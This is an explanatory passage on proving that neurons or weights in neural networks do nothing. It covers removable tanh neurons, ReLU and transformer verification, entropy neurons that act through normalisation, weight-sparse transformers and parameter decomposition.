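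This test could settle some of the cases that Voita and colleagues left open in OPT, whose ReLU neurons mostly receive normalised inputs. A neuron that passes can never fire, though some dead neurons might fail.

For GELU, one of the smoother functions in newer models, the same limit shows only that a neuron's output is tiny. For example, with scaled weights of length 0.1 and a total bias of −8, the output would always be smaller than a millionth.

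### Removable neurons that were not idle

Mathematicians have fully solved the problem of removable neurons for one simple kind of network. It has a single hidden layer and computes

f(x) = k + a₁ · tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ · tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with fewer neurons can compute exactly the same function if, and only if, at least one of four conditions holds. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets them out as follows:

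| Condition on neuron i | How to remove it without changing f | Was it idle? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aᵢ = 0 | delete it | yes |
| bᵢ = 0 | delete it and add its constant output, aᵢ · tanh(cᵢ), to k | no, unless the constant is zero |
| b and c are the same as another neuron's | delete it and add aᵢ to the other neuron's a | no, unless aᵢ is zero |
| b and c are the negatives of another neuron's | delete it and subtract aᵢ from the other neuron's a | no, unless aᵢ is zero |

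(The last column describes what would happen if somebody simply deleted the neuron.)

Take two neurons that satisfy the third condition:

2 · tanh(3x + 1) + 5 · tanh(3x + 1) = 7 · tanh(3x + 1)

As with the duplicate neurons in the pruning example, one neuron can have the same effect as both if its outgoing weight increases, here to 7. Both neurons contributed to the output before the merger.

The fourth condition can produce something stranger. The sum

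5 · tanh(3x + 1) + 5 · tanh(−3x − 1)

is zero for every x, so both neurons can go at once without any adjustment, even though deleting just one would change the output.

Farrugia-Roberts developed an algorithm that reduces any network of this kind to a standard form. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their standard forms match. The paper also proves that if a network has a removable neuron, one can gradually change its weights into those of any same-sized network that computes the same function, without changing the output along the way. In the example, the weights 2 and 5 could become 1 and 6, then 0 and 7. So no one could work out from the outputs alone how the weight is split between the two neurons.

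A second paper, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023), gives a fast way to find the smallest equivalent network. Sorting the neurons by their weights puts exact duplicates next to each other, so the time it takes grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons. But if you picked all the weights at random from a continuous range, the probability of any of the four conditions holding would be zero. Training isn't random and may favour simpler networks, but it will rarely make two weights exactly equal.

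Near-duplicates are more plausible than exact duplicates. If the second neuron above computed tanh(3.001x + 1) instead, merging it into the first would change the output by at most about 0.002. Farrugia-Roberts therefore asks how small a network could become if every weight could first change slightly. This problem is NP-complete. Proposed answers to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

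Merging similar neurons one pair at a time can leave more neurons than necessary. Suppose four neurons are identical except for their biases, which are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each bias may move by up to 0.5. Merging 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 leaves two neurons, but merging 1 with 2 first leaves three.

These theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, though Farrugia-Roberts notes that much of the analysis applies to any single layer of neurons inside a larger network. For ReLU networks with several layers, the paper cites a method by Serra and colleagues (2020) that removes some neurons while exactly preserving the output over a chosen range of inputs. The method doesn't always find the smallest network.

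### The cost of covering every input

To prove that part of a deep network has no effect, one must show that the intact and ablated networks give the same output for every input. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once all their states are fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to check.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but showed that the worst case can often be avoided. Their algorithm considers the two states of a ReLU separately only when it has to, and many ReLUs turn out not to matter for the property being checked. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, while earlier tools could handle only 10 or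 20 neurons in a single layer. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

A language model has finitely many possible prompts of a given length, but too many to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

Modern verifiers save time by calculating limits on each neuron's output, much like the ranges for a and b. When those limits are too loose, they split the problem into cases. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used such a verifier to test null results directly. They started with a whole image classifier and went through its parts in order, permanently setting each one to zero if the output stayed close enough to the original. One version of the test checked the output only on sampled images. The other gave the intact and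 reduced networks the same input and required a proof that their outputs stay close for every small change to the pixels of those images.

The table shows how often the networks reduced by sampling also stayed close throughout the range of small changes. The parts are single neurons in the networks for digits, and filters (groups of neurons that share weights) in the networks for the other images.

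| Images | Reduced by sampling and still close throughout | Parts kept, sampling | Parts kept, proof | Time for the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average, but most of its null results didn't hold even for images very close to the ones tested. The proofs usually required keeping only a few more parts. Some of these may be unnecessary, since a verifier with loose limits can fail to prove that a part is dispensable even when it is.

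Proving that one set of parts is dispensable also doesn't rule out that other sets are. Hadad and colleagues give the example of six components that output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and ⊕ is XOR. The network combines all six outputs with XOR, which always gives x₂. The first component alone would give the same result, and so would the second and fourth together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Whether the network needs the first component therefore depends on which of the others remain.

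### How far verification of transformers has got

Attention is harder to verify than ReLUs because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

A single product shows the difficulty. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then q · k is never more than q − k + 1. Verifiers use limits of this form because they are simple to pass on to the next layer. But when q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1 and the limit is 3. Another valid limit, k − q + 1, gives exactly −1 there but gives 3 when q is −1 and k is 1. Errors like these add up over many products and layers, and the verifier reports a possible violation where there is none. Liu and colleagues combined the two limits and got tighter results on most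 of 1,400 tasks, although the calculations took longer. They tested ten small models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a shrunken version of BERT.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition for verifiers. One benchmark uses two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind. The verifier has 100 seconds to prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1/255 never changes the answer. The competition also included an image classifier without attention that has 138 million weights, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change, so difficulty can't be judged from the number of weights alone.

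*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that one tool has since proved many of these properties of the vision transformers in one to one and a half seconds each, often when no other tool managed a proof. These are still proofs about tiny changes to particular images, in models thousands of times smaller than GPT-2-XL.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a transformer with about 8,000 weights that had learned to close quotation marks and brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. Somani proved that a circuit of three connections always chooses the right quotation mark, and that deleting any of the three changes the choice on at least one input. The circuit for brackets had six connections.

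Somani had to change GPT-2-small to make a proof possible at that scale. The changes included removing layer normalisation, replacing the usual attention and neuron functions with simpler ones, and swapping some attention heads for short programs that a person can check by hand. A circuit of three connections in the altered model gave the right quotation mark on all 1,280 chosen prompts, and the full set of proofs took 67 seconds. Somani also found a prompt outside this set on which the circuit fails.

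Somani's attempts to find a bracket circuit at this scale are more relevant to null results. Small circuits repeatedly matched the correct answers almost perfectly on the data used to find them but made mistakes on new prompts. The only exact circuit kept all 144 heads. Somani's proofs apply to exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so separate tests were needed to check that the exact and rounded results agree.

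### Neurons that act through normalisation

Reading weights can mislead someone who follows only some of the paths through a network. A language model's final step multiplies the residual stream by a table of weights to score every word, so a natural way to judge a neuron in the last layer is to multiply its outgoing weights by the same table. If the results are close to zero for every word, or nearly the same for all of them, the neuron seems to do nothing.

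Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons that fail this test but still affect the model's output. They are called entropy neurons because they control how widely the model spreads its probabilities. In GPT-2-small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on any word's score, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This lengthens the residual stream vector, so normalisation divides everything by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between the scores.

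Suppose the part of the stream that affects the scores has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds 4 at right angles to it. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the model divides by this length, and two words have scores of 9 and 3 before the division, the results are:

| | Length | Scores after dividing | Probability of the first word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neuron present | 5 | 1.8 and 0.6 | 77% |
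| neuron removed | 3 | 3 and 1 | 88% |

The model prefers the same word either way, so a test of accuracy would also miss the neuron.

To confirm this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's output with its average, first normally and then with the divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the effect much smaller, and in some cases the effect nearly disappeared. The team found entropy neurons in several families of models, the largest model being LLaMA-2-7B. These neurons make the model less confident, which slightly hurts its performance when it is right and improves it when it is wrong.

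Entropy neurons have unusually large outgoing weights. Weight decay would normally shrink weights that don't help the model, so the researchers took the large weights as a sign that the neurons mattered in some other way. But a neuron whose outgoing weights are all exactly zero cannot affect the output, through normalisation or any other route.

### Models with most weights at zero

If an ordinary network is too hard to read, researchers can train one that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The others provably do nothing, but only because the training procedure forced them to zero.

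The remaining weights form much simpler circuits. On 20 small tasks, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. One model uses two neurons and one attention head to close a string with the right quotation mark. One neuron detects a quotation mark, the other registers whether it is single or double, and the head copies this information to the end of the string. The task uses only nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network. The other 32 would look idle to someone who tested only this task.

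Gao and colleagues also predicted a failure by reading a circuit. One model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a very long list, the average should become too small, so the model should use too few closing brackets. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that error, which a test set of short lists would not have revealed.

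These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They also still tested circuits mainly by ablation, replacing everything outside the circuit with average values.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

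### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition splits an ordinary trained model's tables of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes in one direction in its output. The model can need a piece to process one word but not the next.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They trained a second network to estimate which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. The model needed about 10,000 pieces at least occasionally, but only 205 at a typical position.

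Their strict standard for calling pieces unneeded requires that any combination of them can be removed, completely or partly, without changing the output. Two pieces that cancel each other out therefore both count as needed, even if the model would work without the pair. This is close to requiring that a piece have no effect even after other parts are damaged, except that the damage is limited to other unneeded pieces.

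The decomposition doesn't fully meet this standard. With only the needed pieces left in place, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a search for the most harmful way to remove unneeded pieces, and measured how far the output moved from the original:

| Steps of searching | KL divergence from the original model |
| --- | --- |
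| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Small effects could add up to this much damage. Suppose about 9,800 pieces are unneeded at some position, and half raise a word's score by 0.001 while the other half lower it by 0.001. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random half changes it very little, but removing only those that raise the score lowers it by 4.9. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but the result shows that "unneeded" here means unneeded under ordinary removals, not under all removals.

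The largest model in this line of work is Qwen-3-8B, which has over a hundred times as many weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split its weights into pieces tied to recognisable patterns in the model's activity, and used such pieces to edit what the model does. They also used the method to recover mechanisms behind the circuit that picks out the right name in sentences about Mary and John. At this size the pieces help explain what the weights do, but they don't prove that any weight does nothing on every possible text.
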